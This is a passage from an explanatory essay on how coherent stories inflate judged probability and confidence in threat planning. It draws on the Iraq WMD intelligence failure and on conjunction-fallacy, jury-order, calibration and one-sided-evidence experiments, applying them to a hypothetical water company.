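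Their credibility was the weaker point. People hoping for asylum may have a reason to offer interesting information even if it is false. One CIA officer observed that Curveball became less helpful once he had the equivalent of a green card. Suppose that such sources report a threat 80% of the time when it is real and 40% of the time when it isn't. Each report then only doubles the odds that the threat is real, and three independent reports bring the probability to about 7%, the same as a single report from one of the better sources.

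### How the CIA checked Curveball

The DIA received Curveball's reports from a foreign intelligence service that refused to let Americans question him. DIA officials did not try to establish whether he was reliable. They saw themselves as a conduit and thought the analysts should judge the reports. The analysts found him credible partly because his descriptions were detailed and technically sound, but mainly because his story fit what they already believed.

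Some of the supporting evidence did little to distinguish a true account from a false one. American contractors showed that the laboratory design would work, but a chemical engineer could have invented one that worked. Other intelligence confirmed that buildings were where the source said they were. At a heated meeting in December 2002, the head of the CIA group responsible for the region objected that this proved only that the source had been there. A liar who had worked there would have described the same buildings, so confirming their locations hardly made the account more likely to be true.

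Satellite images also contradicted him, showing a wall across the path that his mobile laboratories supposedly took. Analysts set the images aside, partly because they did not fit the rest of his account, and guessed that the Iraqis might have put up a temporary wall to deceive satellites. In April 2002, a second foreign service told the CIA that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators, although the service was inclined to believe much of what he said because of the technical detail.

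Despite the group chief's doubts, Secretary of State Colin Powell presented Curveball's information to the United Nations Security Council in February 2003. The National Security Archive, a research organisation that publishes declassified documents, notes that two official inquiries traced Powell's claim about biological weapons mainly to Curveball. Officials disagree about how far up the CIA the warnings went, and the WMD Commission found no evidence that anyone passed them to Powell.

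After the invasion, soldiers found two trailers that looked like the mobile laboratories Curveball had described. He saw photographs of them and said that some components were similar, but he could not independently confirm his own story. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded that the trailers were almost certainly for making hydrogen. Investigators also found that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the programme began, and had been abroad during a fatal laboratory accident he claimed to have witnessed.

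### Aluminium tubes and forged documents

Most agencies thought the strongest evidence that Iraq had a nuclear programme was its attempts to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA believed the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium. CIA analysts became more confident when the army's National Ground Intelligence Center, which had expertise in conventional weapons, judged that the tubes were poorly suited to rockets. This second opinion came from a separate group of specialists, but it was wrong.

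The Department of Energy, which had most of the government's nuclear expertise, thought the tubes were badly suited to centrifuges and more likely meant for rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed. In 1996, Iraq had told inspectors about rockets that used tubes of the same material and exactly the same dimensions.

CIA officials told policymakers about the dispute but stressed that all the agencies agreed the tubes *could* work in a centrifuge. That agreement was very weak evidence that Iraq wanted them for centrifuges, because the tubes had the same physical properties whatever their purpose. Experts would have agreed that they could work in a centrifuge even if Iraq had bought them for rockets. Two more agencies sided with the CIA when the estimate was drawn up, but they were judging the same tubes and had not found separate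 evidence.

Evidence gathered before and after the invasion showed that Iraq had not planned to use the tubes in centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2003). The Iraq Survey Group was puzzled that Iraq had demanded such precise tubes from abroad while accepting worse ones made at home. It concluded that frightened engineers had tightened the specifications, partly to look effective to a demanding boss. An analyst in 2002 who preferred the account with the fewest unexplained details could easily have chosen the centrifuge explanation over this messier, true one.

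The agencies' agreement about the nuclear programme also hid a disagreement over the evidence. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still concluded that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. It relied on purchases of magnets and other equipment, the regrouping of nuclear scientists, activity at suspect sites, and reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa.

The main reports about uranium were nearly copies of one another. A foreign service supplied three of them, describing a supposed deal with Niger, and the CIA later concluded that they rested on forged documents. The documents contained misspellings, forged signatures and a reference to "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", which was a Friday. The atomic energy agency recognised the forgery as soon as it examined them. The CIA had been able to obtain the documents since October 2002 but did not examine them properly for months.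 Most agencies had given the African reports little weight, so this error alone did not decide the estimate.

### Judgements built on earlier judgements

The agencies had little recent information about Iraq, so their analysts relied on its history and assumed that it probably still had hidden weapons and wanted more. The WMD Commission thought this was a reasonable hypothesis, but found that it had hardened into a presumption, which made analysts more willing to accept flawed evidence. Once analysts used the presumption to decide which reports to believe, the reports they accepted were bound to agree with it, so the agreement came partly from the selection.

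The agencies' language also became firmer while the evidence for mobile laboratories still came mostly from one man. In December 2000, the agencies wrote that credible reporting from a single source suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001, CIA analysts judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. In September 2002, the CIA's director, George Tenet, told senators that "we know" Iraq had developed mobile production. A policymaker who read these statements in order might have thought that evidence from several sources was strengthening the case.

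Because of the presumption, analysts even counted missing evidence as support. A CIA memorandum reported that years of fruitless searches by United Nations inspectors indicated that the mobile laboratories were well hidden. But a search is certain to fail if there are no laboratories and may succeed if there are some, so a failed search can never raise the probability that they exist. It leaves that probability unchanged if the hiding is perfect and otherwise lowers it. Suppose three good reports have brought the probability to 84%, and each independent search would find a real laboratory half the time. One fruitless search lowers the probability to 72%, and five lower it to 14%.

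### Other explanations for the error and the war

Iraq had concealed weapons before, which explains much of the agencies' belief even without Curveball. Before the Gulf War of 1991, they estimated that Iraq might have up to 1,000 litres of biological agents. Iraq later admitted producing about 30,000. Inspectors also discovered after that war that Iraq's nuclear programme was far more advanced than the agencies had thought. An analyst who remembered this would have started with a probability higher than 1%. Someone who starts from 50% needs only one report of the quality in the invented example to reach 89%.

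Other countries' intelligence services also believed that Iraq had such weapons, but their judgments were only partly independent. They knew the same history, and more than one received Curveball's reports. Some were also less sure than others. The British thought the tubes might suit a centrifuge after some changes but saw no definite evidence that Iraq wanted them for that purpose.

Pressure from policymakers could also explain the agreement. If analysts in several agencies had known which answer the White House wanted, their agreement would have had a common cause unrelated to Iraq. The WMD Commission found no evidence of such pressure, and all the analysts denied that it had changed their judgements. But people may not notice or admit this kind of influence, and the commission was not authorised to investigate how policymakers had used the intelligence (quoted in SourceWatch, *Commission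 on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*). The Carnegie Endowment (2005) complained that, as a result, nobody could say whether the agencies had needed more pushing or had already been pushed too much by the White House.

The decision to invade is separate from the mistake about the weapons. The commission's account begins "as war loomed", so war was already a prospect when the agencies wrote the estimate. American leaders may have wanted to remove Saddam Hussein for reasons that had little to do with the estimate, such as his treatment of Iraqis or their hopes for the region. A more accurate estimate might then have changed how they argued for the war without changing their decision. Officials who followed the "one percent doctrine" could also have favoured an invasion on much weaker evidence than the agencies gave them.

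## Experiments on how stories change judged probability

The analysts who believed Iraq had weapons had a coherent story, but they also knew that Iraq had hidden weapons before, so it is hard to tell how much the coherence mattered. An experimenter can isolate the role of coherence by asking two groups about the same event and changing only the story. Such experiments test the third step of the suspected chain, in which a person mistakes coherence for probability. Many experimenters have found this effect, but it depends heavily on how the question is worded, and very few have asked participants to spend money.

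### Forecasts with and without a cause

In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and the same suspension. The second group gave higher estimates, contrary to the conjunction rule, which says that two events together cannot be more probable than either one alone.

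Other versions of the experiment followed the same plan. A group of 245 students at the University of British Columbia answered the flood question and similar ones in April 1982.

| Who answered | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | US-Soviet relations suspended: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and relations suspended: 0.47% | 3.4 |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% | 1.6 |
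| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% | 1.4 |

In this between-subjects design, each forecaster saw only one of the questions about Poland and had no chance to notice that one event includes the other. Tversky and Kahneman argue that this is closer to everyday reasoning than a test that puts the two questions side by side. A planner usually hears one version of a threat story and has no shorter version to compare it with. The drawback is that no single forecaster contradicted himself. The error appears only when the two groups' answers are compared, and it counts as an error only if the groups would have agreed when given the same question.

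The figures in the table are geometric means. The geometric mean of three estimates is the cube root of their product. For estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 10%, it is 1%, while the ordinary average is 3.7% because the largest estimate dominates it. The geometric mean suits small probabilities because people's estimates of them tend to differ by factors of ten. The means are rough because participants had to choose from nine values, ranging from "less than .01%" to "50% or more".

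The two groups' answers are inconsistent, but this doesn't show which answer was wrong. The story about Poland may have led the forecasters who read it to give too high a figure, or the other forecasters may have given too low a figure because they didn't think of Poland or any other way for relations to collapse. Tversky and Kahneman allow for both possibilities. In the second case, the story would have been partly useful because it reminded people of a route they had left out. The oil question gives some support to this second explanation. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that its effect was smaller because a large drop in consumption already brings a price rise to mind, so the longer version added less new information.

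The effect matters to a planner only if it moves an estimate across the threshold for acting. The water company's measure is worth buying if the threat's probability is above 0.5% a year. Both estimates of a diplomatic break are below 0.5% and both estimates of a flood are above it, so a planner with that threshold would have made the same decision with either estimate of each event. With a threshold of 0.3%, the Polish story would have changed the decision. Tversky and Kahneman warn that they designed their problems to produce errors, so the results don't measure how often planners make such errors in ordinary work.

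### Why a cause makes an outcome seem likelier

Tversky and Kahneman propose that people find it more natural to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than to judge how likely both are together. Suppose, with invented figures, that an invasion of Poland has a 1% chance of happening and that relations would have a 25% chance of breaking down if it did. The probability of both is 0.25%. A forecaster who reads the story first thinks of the 25%, because the causal link suggests it, and then lowers it because the invasion itself is unlikely. If he doesn't lower it enough, his estimate will be too high because the 25% has served as an anchor, a starting value that pulls the final estimate towards itself.

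A question about a health survey shows part of this process. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students to estimate what percentage of the men in the survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had a heart attack. Of these students, 65% mistakenly gave the second group a higher figure than the first, putting it at 45% on average. Different students were asked what percentage of the men over 55 had had a heart attack, and their average answer was 59%. So the students who made the error had not simply answered this conditional question by mistake. Their lower figure is consistent with starting from the conditional percentage and adjusting it, though other processes could also produce it.

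Another version gives better evidence that the connection between the parts matters. Students judged whether it was more probable that a Mr F., whom surveyors had picked at random, had had a heart attack or that he had had a heart attack and was over 55. Fifty-eight percent wrongly chose the longer statement, but only 29% did so when the added detail was that an unrelated Mr G. was over 55. Mr G. was just as likely to be over 55 as Mr F., so the parts were equally probable in both cases.

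People don't always judge the probability of two events happening together by averaging the probabilities of each. In one experiment, 96 students answered a question about Peter, a runner whose best time for the mile was 4 minutes 6 seconds. Nearly half thought it more probable that he would run a fast second half and finish in under 4 minutes than either event considered separately. Averaging can't produce this result, because an average is never higher than all the numbers that go into it.

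Adding a motive also makes an event seem more probable. Tversky and Kahneman told 171 students that police were investigating John P., a mild-mannered but secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling. The students ranked four possible conclusions of the investigation, with 1 as the most probable. For half of them, one conclusion was that he had killed an employee. For the other half, it was that he had killed an employee "to prevent him from talking to the police". The killing received an average rank of 3.17 without the motive and 2.90 with it. The share of students who thought the killing more probable than drug addiction, another item on the list, was 23% without the motive and 50% with it.

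The students only gave rankings, so their estimate of the murder may have risen by a lot or a little. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to raise an act's judged probability when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and doesn't come to mind unprompted. Telling the water company that its former employee wants revenge might therefore make little difference, because the board would have thought of revenge anyway. A consultant who suggests that the man wants to destroy evidence of falsified safety tests might raise the board's estimate more, even if the consultant has made up the claim about the tests.

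### Evidence in story order

Courts are a natural place to study stories, because jurors hear evidence in pieces and have to assemble it. Pennington and Hastie, whose criteria for a good story appeared earlier, think people often do the same in other complex decisions (*Explanation-Based Decision Making*, 1987). In an earlier study, *Evidence Evaluation in Complex Decision Making* (1986), they had people from real jury pools decide individually on a verdict. This kind of study can't show whether people's stories led to their verdicts or whether they chose a verdict first and then told a story to match.

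Pennington and Hastie tested whether the story influences the verdict or the reverse in two experiments published in 1988. OnFiction's *Juries and Stories* (2011) describes the first, in which participants read the evidence, gave a verdict and then took an unexpected memory test. Participants were more likely to recognise statements that belonged to the story behind their own verdict. This fits the theory, but the memory test came after the verdict, so the result doesn't show whether participants formed the story before or after they chose the verdict.

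The second experiment varied the order of the evidence but not its content. According to *Persuading a Jury* (sali97, 2016), a set of student revision cards, 130 paid students listened to a recording of a trial based on a real case. The defendant had stabbed a man in a fight and claimed self-defence. Each side's evidence came either in story order, which followed the sequence of events, or in witness order, which grouped it by the person who gave it. The table gives the percentage of participants who found the defendant guilty of murder.

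| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

Reordering the same evidence could move the rate of guilty verdicts from 31%, when only the defense used story order, to 78%, when only the prosecution did. The rates were almost equal when both sides used story order (59%) and when neither did (63%), so story order mainly helped a side when the other side didn't use it. Participants also tended to be more confident when they heard the evidence in story order.

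Planners may often be like the jurors in the top right corner of the table, because a consultant presents the threat as a story while the evidence against it is scattered facts. If the result carries over to planning, a planner could reduce the effect by having someone arrange those facts into a story too.

Pennington and Hastie reported in 1992 that making a story easier or harder to construct changed verdicts and the influence of information about the witnesses' credibility, although participants in all conditions remembered the evidence equally well. This suggests that story order does not affect verdicts just by making evidence easier to remember. They also found that participants who gave a single judgement at the end behaved as the story theory predicts, while those who gave a judgement after each block of evidence behaved more as if they were adjusting a running total.

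Other researchers have had mixed results with the order of evidence. The change from 31% to 78% is also a change in verdicts, which depend on more than judged probability. Two jurors may both think a defendant 80% likely to be guilty and still disagree about whether that is enough to convict. The change could therefore reflect fairly small shifts in judged probability among people who were close to their threshold for convicting, so the experiment resembles the fourth step of the chain as well as the third. A board whose estimate is already near its threshold for acting might similarly change its decision after a small change in that estimate.

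### Imagining and explaining an event

A story can also affect people's judgment when they imagine it themselves. Before the American presidential election of 1976, John Carroll (1978) asked participants to imagine that either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford had won. Those who imagined Carter winning then gave him a better chance than those who imagined Ford winning did. An experiment about a college football team's season had a similar result. The participants had learned nothing new about the candidates or the team. Larry Gregory, Robert Cialdini and Kathleen Carpenter (1982) extended the finding to events in people's own lives. Participants who imagined being arrested or winning a prize came to think it more likely to happen to them.

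Carroll attributed his results to how easily people could bring an event to mind after imagining it. If he was right, trying to imagine an event should make it seem less likely when the event is hard to imagine. Steven Sherman and colleagues tested this in 1985 by telling students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on their campus. Some read about symptoms that were easy to imagine, such as headaches, muscle aches and low energy. Others read about symptoms that were hard to imagine, including an inflamed liver, a malfunctioning nervous system and a vague sense of disorientation. Students who tried to imagine having the disease with the easy symptoms thought they were more likely to catch it than students who had only read about it. Students who tried to imagine the difficult symptoms thought they were less likely to catch it.

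This result complicates the usual advice to have planners imagine a neglected threat so that they take it seriously. If the threat is unfamiliar or abstract, the effort of imagining it may convince them that it won't happen. Relying on ease of imagining could therefore lead planners to dismiss real threats as well as accept mistaken ones. However, the experiment concerns ease of imagining more than coherence, since a headache is no more causally connected to the disease than an inflamed liver is.

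Derek Koehler's 1991 review of such experiments, *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment*, gives a different account. To explain or imagine an event, a person has to assume temporarily that it is true. While he does, he sees the problem from that point of view, reads ambiguous evidence as support and looks for more support. Some of these effects persist after he finishes the exercise. On this account, the risk comes from working on only one hypothesis, so an analyst who spends a month writing a detailed sabotage scenario could be more affected than the board that reads it.

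### The dispute over wording

The most famous conjunction problem is about a woman named Linda rather than a threat. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether it was more probable that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. The added detail fits Linda's character, whereas the invasion of Poland supplies a cause. Tversky and Kahneman attributed both kinds of error to the same habit of answering a question about probability with an easier judgement.

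Their critics thought that many participants had made no error. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, point out that "probable" has many meanings in ordinary language, including "plausible" and "credible". In a normal conversation, people assume that what they are told is relevant. The description of Linda is irrelevant if the question is only about the mathematics of conjunctions, so a sensible listener concludes that the experimenter wants to know which statement suits her, and "feminist bank teller" is a good answer to that question.

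To test this, Hertwig and Gigerenzer gave the problem to 18 students in Munich, 15 of whom broke the conjunction rule. The students then had to explain the question to an imaginary person who did not know the word "probability". Only 7 of their 39 paraphrases were mathematical, and 12 of the 15 students who had broken the rule gave no mathematical paraphrase. The sample was small. The students also explained the word after they had answered, so some may have chosen a meaning that suited their answer.

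The objection is less convincing for the Istanbul forecasters, who gave percentages, because a figure such as 0.47% is hard to read as a rating of a story's plausibility. It is also less convincing for the 103 physicians to whom Tversky and Kahneman gave problems about patients' symptoms. On average, 91% of their direct comparisons ranked an unlikely symptom combined with a typical one above the unlikely symptom alone. Of the 62 physicians asked whether they had taken the unlikely symptom alone to mean that the patient had no others, 60 said they had not. When 24 other physicians saw their own errors in a group discussion, most seemed surprised and dismayed, and none defended their answers.

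Even where the critics are right, a planner may still have a problem. Suppose a security adviser tells the water company that revenge poisoning is "more probable" than poisoning in general, meaning that it makes more sense. Given what he means by the word, he has made no mistake. But if the board misunderstands him and multiplies his answer by the expected loss, it has used plausibility as a probability.

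The critics' second point concerns frequencies. Tversky and Kahneman themselves had found that the error rate in the heart-attack problem fell from 65% to 25% when they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description instead of what percentage did, and to 11% when the students also estimated the number of men over 55 first. Gerd Gigerenzer argued that errors of this kind largely disappear when people think in frequencies. Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky* that the two sides agreed about much of the evidence but disagreed about its meaning. Gigerenzer also denied that probability applies to single events such as Linda's career. A water company that accepted this view would have to restate its action threshold as a frequency among many similar reservoirs.

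In 1996, Kahneman and Tversky replied with a test in which participants estimated how many of 1,000 women like Linda fitted each description. Most of those who saw both "bank tellers" and "bank tellers and active feminists" obeyed the rule that feminist bank tellers cannot outnumber bank tellers. When different groups saw the two descriptions, the estimates for feminist bank tellers were higher. Gigerenzer answered that no participant had been inconsistent, since none had judged both. Kahneman and Tversky thought this was like saying that a drug trial proves nothing because no patient takes both drugs. The comparison between separate groups is more relevant to planning. If the water company would judge the consultant's long story more likely than his short one, its decision may depend on which version he writes.

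### The joint experiments and their replication

Ralph Hertwig then raised another doubt, about the word "and". "We invited friends and colleagues" usually means that both groups were invited, so "bank tellers and active feminists" might mean everyone who is either. In his experiment in Munich, students estimated that 132 of 1,000 women like Linda were bank tellers and 337 were "bank tellers and active feminists". The error disappeared with the clearer phrase "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement", for which they estimated only 125.

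Hertwig and Kahneman agreed to settle the matter together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and the three published the results in *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001). Hertwig and Kahneman chose a new phrase, "bank tellers and are feminists", which both accepted as unambiguous. Kahneman predicted that it would still produce the error, and Hertwig predicted that it would not. Each participant estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. In some experiments they also judged filler items (other descriptions, such as "high school teachers").

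Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the test online with 1,032 people, following a plan they had published in advance (*Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, 2021). The table shows the average estimates for Linda.

| Experiment | Filler items | Bank tellers | "Bank tellers and feminists" | "Bank tellers and are feminists" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
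| Joint experiment 1 | 1 | 24.6 | 39.9 | 40.2 |
| Joint experiment 2 | None | 21.4 | 30.4 | 21.8 |
| Joint experiment 3 | 5 | 14.3 | 26.4 | 22.8 |
| Replication, 2021 | None | 9.9 | 18.8 | 19.6 |

Kahneman's prediction held in the first and third joint experiments, and Hertwig's held in the second. Both concluded that filler items encourage people to compare descriptions, which makes the error more likely. They disagreed about why. Kahneman thought that people who saw a single description read it more carefully. Hertwig noticed that the fillers in the third experiment lowered the estimate for bank tellers but hardly changed the estimate for the unambiguous phrase, so the choice of fillers could create or remove the effect.

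The replication went against Hertwig's account of Linda, because the clear phrase and the ambiguous one gave nearly the same result. It also fits badly with Kahneman's explanation of the second experiment, because it used no filler items. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008) returned to the ambiguity of "and" in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, but Katya Tentori, Nicolao Bonini and Daniel Osherson had already found that most participants understood the word as the experimenters intended, and that those who did still made the error.

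Results were less consistent for a second character, James, a rebellious former student from a bohemian family. Participants estimated how many people like him were Republicans, or both Republicans and artists. The joint experiments produced the error in only some versions. In the replication, the estimate was 18.4 for Republicans and about 15 for Republican artists, so there was no error on average. FORRT's *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, an entry in an atlas of replications, therefore records the outcome as mixed.

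Chandrashekar and colleagues suggest that the conjunction error was weaker for James because his description fit an artist less well than Linda's fit a feminist. Participants thought that 58 of 100 people like Linda were feminists, but only 36 of 100 people like James were artists. Earlier research found that the error is more common when a very unlikely statement is joined to a likely one. Threat stories often join an improbable attack to a believable grudge in this way. But the James result suggests that adding a fitting detail may not always raise an estimate.

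### Experts, threats and money

Psychologists have studied each part of the planner's situation, but usually in separate experiments. These experiments differ in who took part, what they judged and whether their answers had consequences.

| Study | Participants | Subject | What they gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Istanbul | Mostly professional forecasters | Diplomatic break, fall in oil use | Probabilities |
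| Flood | Students | Natural disaster | Probabilities |
| John P. | Students | Suspected murder | Rankings |
| Symptoms | Physicians | Patients' conditions | Rankings |
| Story order | Students | Past killing | Verdicts in a mock trial |
| Invented disease | Students | Illness | Ratings of likelihood |
| Linda and James | Students, later an online sample | Strangers' jobs and politics | Estimated numbers |
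| Dice | Students | Chance | Bets, about half with real prizes |
| Cable television | Homeowners | A consumer service | Purchases |

The Istanbul study most resembles planning, since its participants were mostly experts and a break between two nuclear powers is a serious threat. But the participants did not have to recommend or pay for a precaution. The physicians were also experts, but they only ranked symptoms and did not choose a treatment.

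In a dice experiment, Tversky and Kahneman offered students $25 if a sequence they had chosen appeared during 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red. Another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start, which made it look more typical of a mostly green die. The longer sequence can't appear unless the shorter one does, so it is never the better bet. Among the 125 students who played for real, 65% chose it, compared with 62% of those who only imagined playing. The real prize did not reduce the error, although the students risked only a better chance of winning it, not their own money.

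Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter did measure spending, in a study of homeowners in Arizona. Some homeowners heard about the advantages of cable television, which was new to the area. Others had to imagine themselves enjoying those advantages. Some weeks later, about 20% of the first group and 47% of the second had subscribed, so a story that people told themselves did affect what they bought. But the homeowners were buying a pleasure they could be fairly sure of getting if they paid, and they may have subscribed because they wanted it more, without changing their minds about how probable anything was. A water company that pays for new locks after hearing about a poisoning might likewise be acting on dread rather than a higher estimate of the risk.

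## How a coherent story produces overconfidence

The story about Poland led the Istanbul forecasters to give a diplomatic break a higher probability. Overconfidence is a separate error. It means being too sure of an estimate, whether that estimate is high or low. A planner can put a threat's probability far too high and still treat the figure as a rough guess.

The two errors waste money in different ways. Suppose the water company estimates a 1% yearly probability of poisoning, twice the probability that would justify buying its $2 million measure. If the right figure is 0.1%, the estimate is inflated, and the company pays $2 million a year to avoid an average yearly loss of $400,000.

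Now suppose that 1% is a fair but very uncertain estimate, because on the company's evidence the probability is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. Buying the measure immediately would still gain the company an average of $2 million a year after costs, but it would do better to find out first which figure is right. If the probability is 0.1%, the company can skip the measure, and if it is 1.9%, the company can buy it and gain $5.6 million. The average gain is then $2.8 million, so an investigation that settled the matter would be worth up to $800,000 in its first year. A board that feels sure of its 1% has no reason to order an investigation, so there is a 50% chance that it will keep paying for a measure that an investigation would have ruled out.

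### Calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events happen as often as the forecaster's probabilities imply. For example, about 10% of the events rated at 10% should happen. Suppose three analysts each assess 300 threats, rating 100 at 10%, 100 at 50% and 100 at 90%. The table shows how many threats in each group of 100 came true.

| Probability given | Well-calibrated analyst | Inflating analyst | Overconfident analyst |
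|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 50% | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| 90% | 90 | 60 | 75 |

Each analyst's figures implied that 150 threats would come true. Only 95 of the inflating analyst's did, compared with exactly 150 of the overconfident analyst's. The overconfident analyst's estimates are therefore right on average, but his low figures are too low and his high figures are too high. A quarter of the threats he rated at 10% came true, and a planner who relied on him would ignore real threats as well as accept mistaken ones. Since most threats to a reservoir are unlikely, overconfidence alone would tend to make the water company dismiss them too quickly. It leads to wasted precautions when something else, such as a good story, has already made the planner inclined to believe in the threat.

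Good calibration isn't enough to make a forecaster useful. An analyst who gave each of the first analyst's 300 threats a 50% probability would be perfectly calibrated, because 150 of them came true. But nobody could use his forecasts to choose which threats to guard against. He would lack discrimination, the ability to give high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't. In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins calls such a forecaster a fence sitter.

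When people forecast a quantity, such as a number of votes, researchers often ask them for a range that they are 90% sure contains the right answer. A well-calibrated person's ranges contain it 90% of the time. In practice, the share is often as low as half, which means people make their ranges too narrow.

*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training improved forecasters' accuracy by 6 to 11% in four years of geopolitical forecasting tournaments. But these forecasters answered questions whose outcomes soon became known. The water company has one reservoir and may wait decades without learning whether its estimate was accurate.

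### The illusion of validity

If people seldom find out how accurate they are, their confidence must rest on something else. Kahneman and Tversky (1973), in *On the Psychology of Prediction*, proposed that it rests largely on how well the information fits together. For example, people predict a B average more confidently for a student with two Bs than for a student with an A and a C, even though the two students are equally hard to predict in the standard statistical model for such predictions.

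Kahneman and Tversky tested the idea by asking participants to predict students' college grades from pairs of aptitude tests. They told participants that all the tests predicted grades equally well. The scores on one pair of tests were highly correlated, meaning that a student who did well on one usually did well on the other. The scores on the other pair were unrelated. Participants were more confident when they used the correlated pair, whether they predicted high or low grades, although the unrelated pair allows better predictions.

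A little algebra shows why the unrelated pair is better. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. If each test has a correlation of r with grades, and the tests have a correlation of c with each other, the share of the variation in grades that the two tests jointly account for is

2r² / (1 + c).

Suppose a test has a correlation of 0.4 with grades, so that it accounts for 16% of the variation in them. Adding a second test that predicts grades equally well raises this to 32% if the two tests are uncorrelated, but only to about 18% if their correlation is 0.8, because the second test then mostly repeats what the first has measured. This repetition makes the tests agree, and the agreement makes people feel sure, as it does when one source copies another's report about the reservoir.

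Kahneman and Tversky called this confidence in highly fallible judgements the illusion of validity, and noticed that it often persists when people know the judgements are unreliable. Experienced officers on the Israeli army's selection board assessed candidates over several days and predicted their final grades at officer training school. The officers knew of research that put the correlation between such predictions and results at only 0.2 to 0.4. With a correlation of 0.3, a candidate who seems far above average should get a prediction only about three tenths as far above average. Yet in over 200 cases, the officers predicted top grades as often as candidates earned them. The only obvious difference between the predicted and actual grades was that the officers predicted too few failures.

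People are also more confident when they predict outstanding success or utter failure than when they predict a mediocre result, although their extreme predictions tend to miss by the most. Threat stories usually end in an extreme outcome, so the same habit might make planners surer of them. However, Kahneman and Tversky studied grades, and two matching test scores are coherent only in the sense that they agree. They have no equivalent of a threat story's motive or chain of events.

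### Hearing one side of a dispute

Legal arguments are closer to threat stories, because each side gives a connected account of what happened and why it matters. In *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996) gave students six simplified legal cases and asked them to predict how many of 20 jurors had sided with the plaintiff. The jurors were other students who had read both sides' arguments and voted separately. Some of the predicting students also read both sides, while others read the background and only one side's arguments.

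The researchers made it as easy as they could for students to allow for the missing side. They repeatedly reminded the students that the jurors had seen more than the students had. The arguments added no facts to the background, and most were easy to guess in advance. In one case, a union official sued a shop for having him arrested when he refused to stop talking to staff on the shop floor. His side argued that the manager had changed a long-standing custom to intimidate him, and the shop argued that the union contract allowed the change.

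Students still leaned towards the side they had read. In a second version, actors playing lawyers argued two of the cases on film, and the effect was larger.

| Average number of votes predicted for the plaintiff, out of 20 | Plaintiff's side only | Both sides | Defendant's side only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written cases | 12.3 | 11.3 | 9.5 |
| Filmed cases | 12.6 | 9.9 | 7.7 |

The researchers also asked for a 90% range around each prediction. Students who knew only one side gave narrower ranges than students who knew both, although they should have given wider ones because they had an extra reason to be unsure. Their ranges averaged 10.4 votes for the written cases and 7.9 for the filmed cases, compared with 11.1 and 8.6 for students who knew both sides. The students who knew only one side were no more accurate, and those who had read only the plaintiff's written arguments were clearly less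 accurate.

One-sided evidence affected the predictions much more than it affected confidence. In the filmed cases, switching sides moved the average prediction by nearly five votes, while leaving out one side narrowed the range by less than one. If planners behave the same way, a one-sided threat story will do harm mainly by inflating their estimate of the threat. The extra confidence still matters because missing evidence should make planners less confident.

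The bias was greatest when both sides had strong, equally persuasive arguments, and small when jurors nearly all agreed. So a consultant's story may mislead the water company most when there is a good case against the story that nobody has presented.

Brenner and colleagues then found that asking one question removed much of the bias. Before predicting the vote, half of a new group rated how weak or strong they expected the other side's arguments to be, compared with the ones they had read. The gap in predictions between those who had read the plaintiff's side and those who had read the defendant's fell from 7.1 votes to 2.7. On average, the students who were asked expected the unseen arguments to be only slightly weaker. This suggests that the others had failed to think about the missing side more than they had underrated it.

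In *Reasons for Confidence*, Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) suspected that people become too sure of an answer because they look for evidence in its favour and disregard evidence against it. They found that participants' confidence matched their accuracy better when they had to write down a reason their answer might be wrong. Writing down a reason in its favour did not help, presumably because participants had already thought of some.

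More information can make people more or less confident, depending on whether it is consistent. Brenner and colleagues compare two earlier lines of research. In 1965, Stuart Oskamp gave psychologists a patient's case history in stages. Their confidence rose from 33% to 53% as they read more, but their accuracy stayed below 30%. The later stages mostly fitted what they had already read. Dane Peterson and Gordon Pitz asked people to predict how many games a baseball team would win. Adding conflicting information, such as good pitching and poor hitting, generally led people to give wider ranges, which suggests they were less sure.

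### Describing a possibility in parts

A consultant can also raise the judged probability of a threat by listing the ways it could happen. In *Support Theory* (1994), Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained this by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events instead of to the events themselves. "Someone poisons the reservoir" and "a former employee, a contractor, a stranger or anyone else poisons the reservoir" describe the same event, but the longer description usually seems more probable. They called this kind of listing "unpacking".

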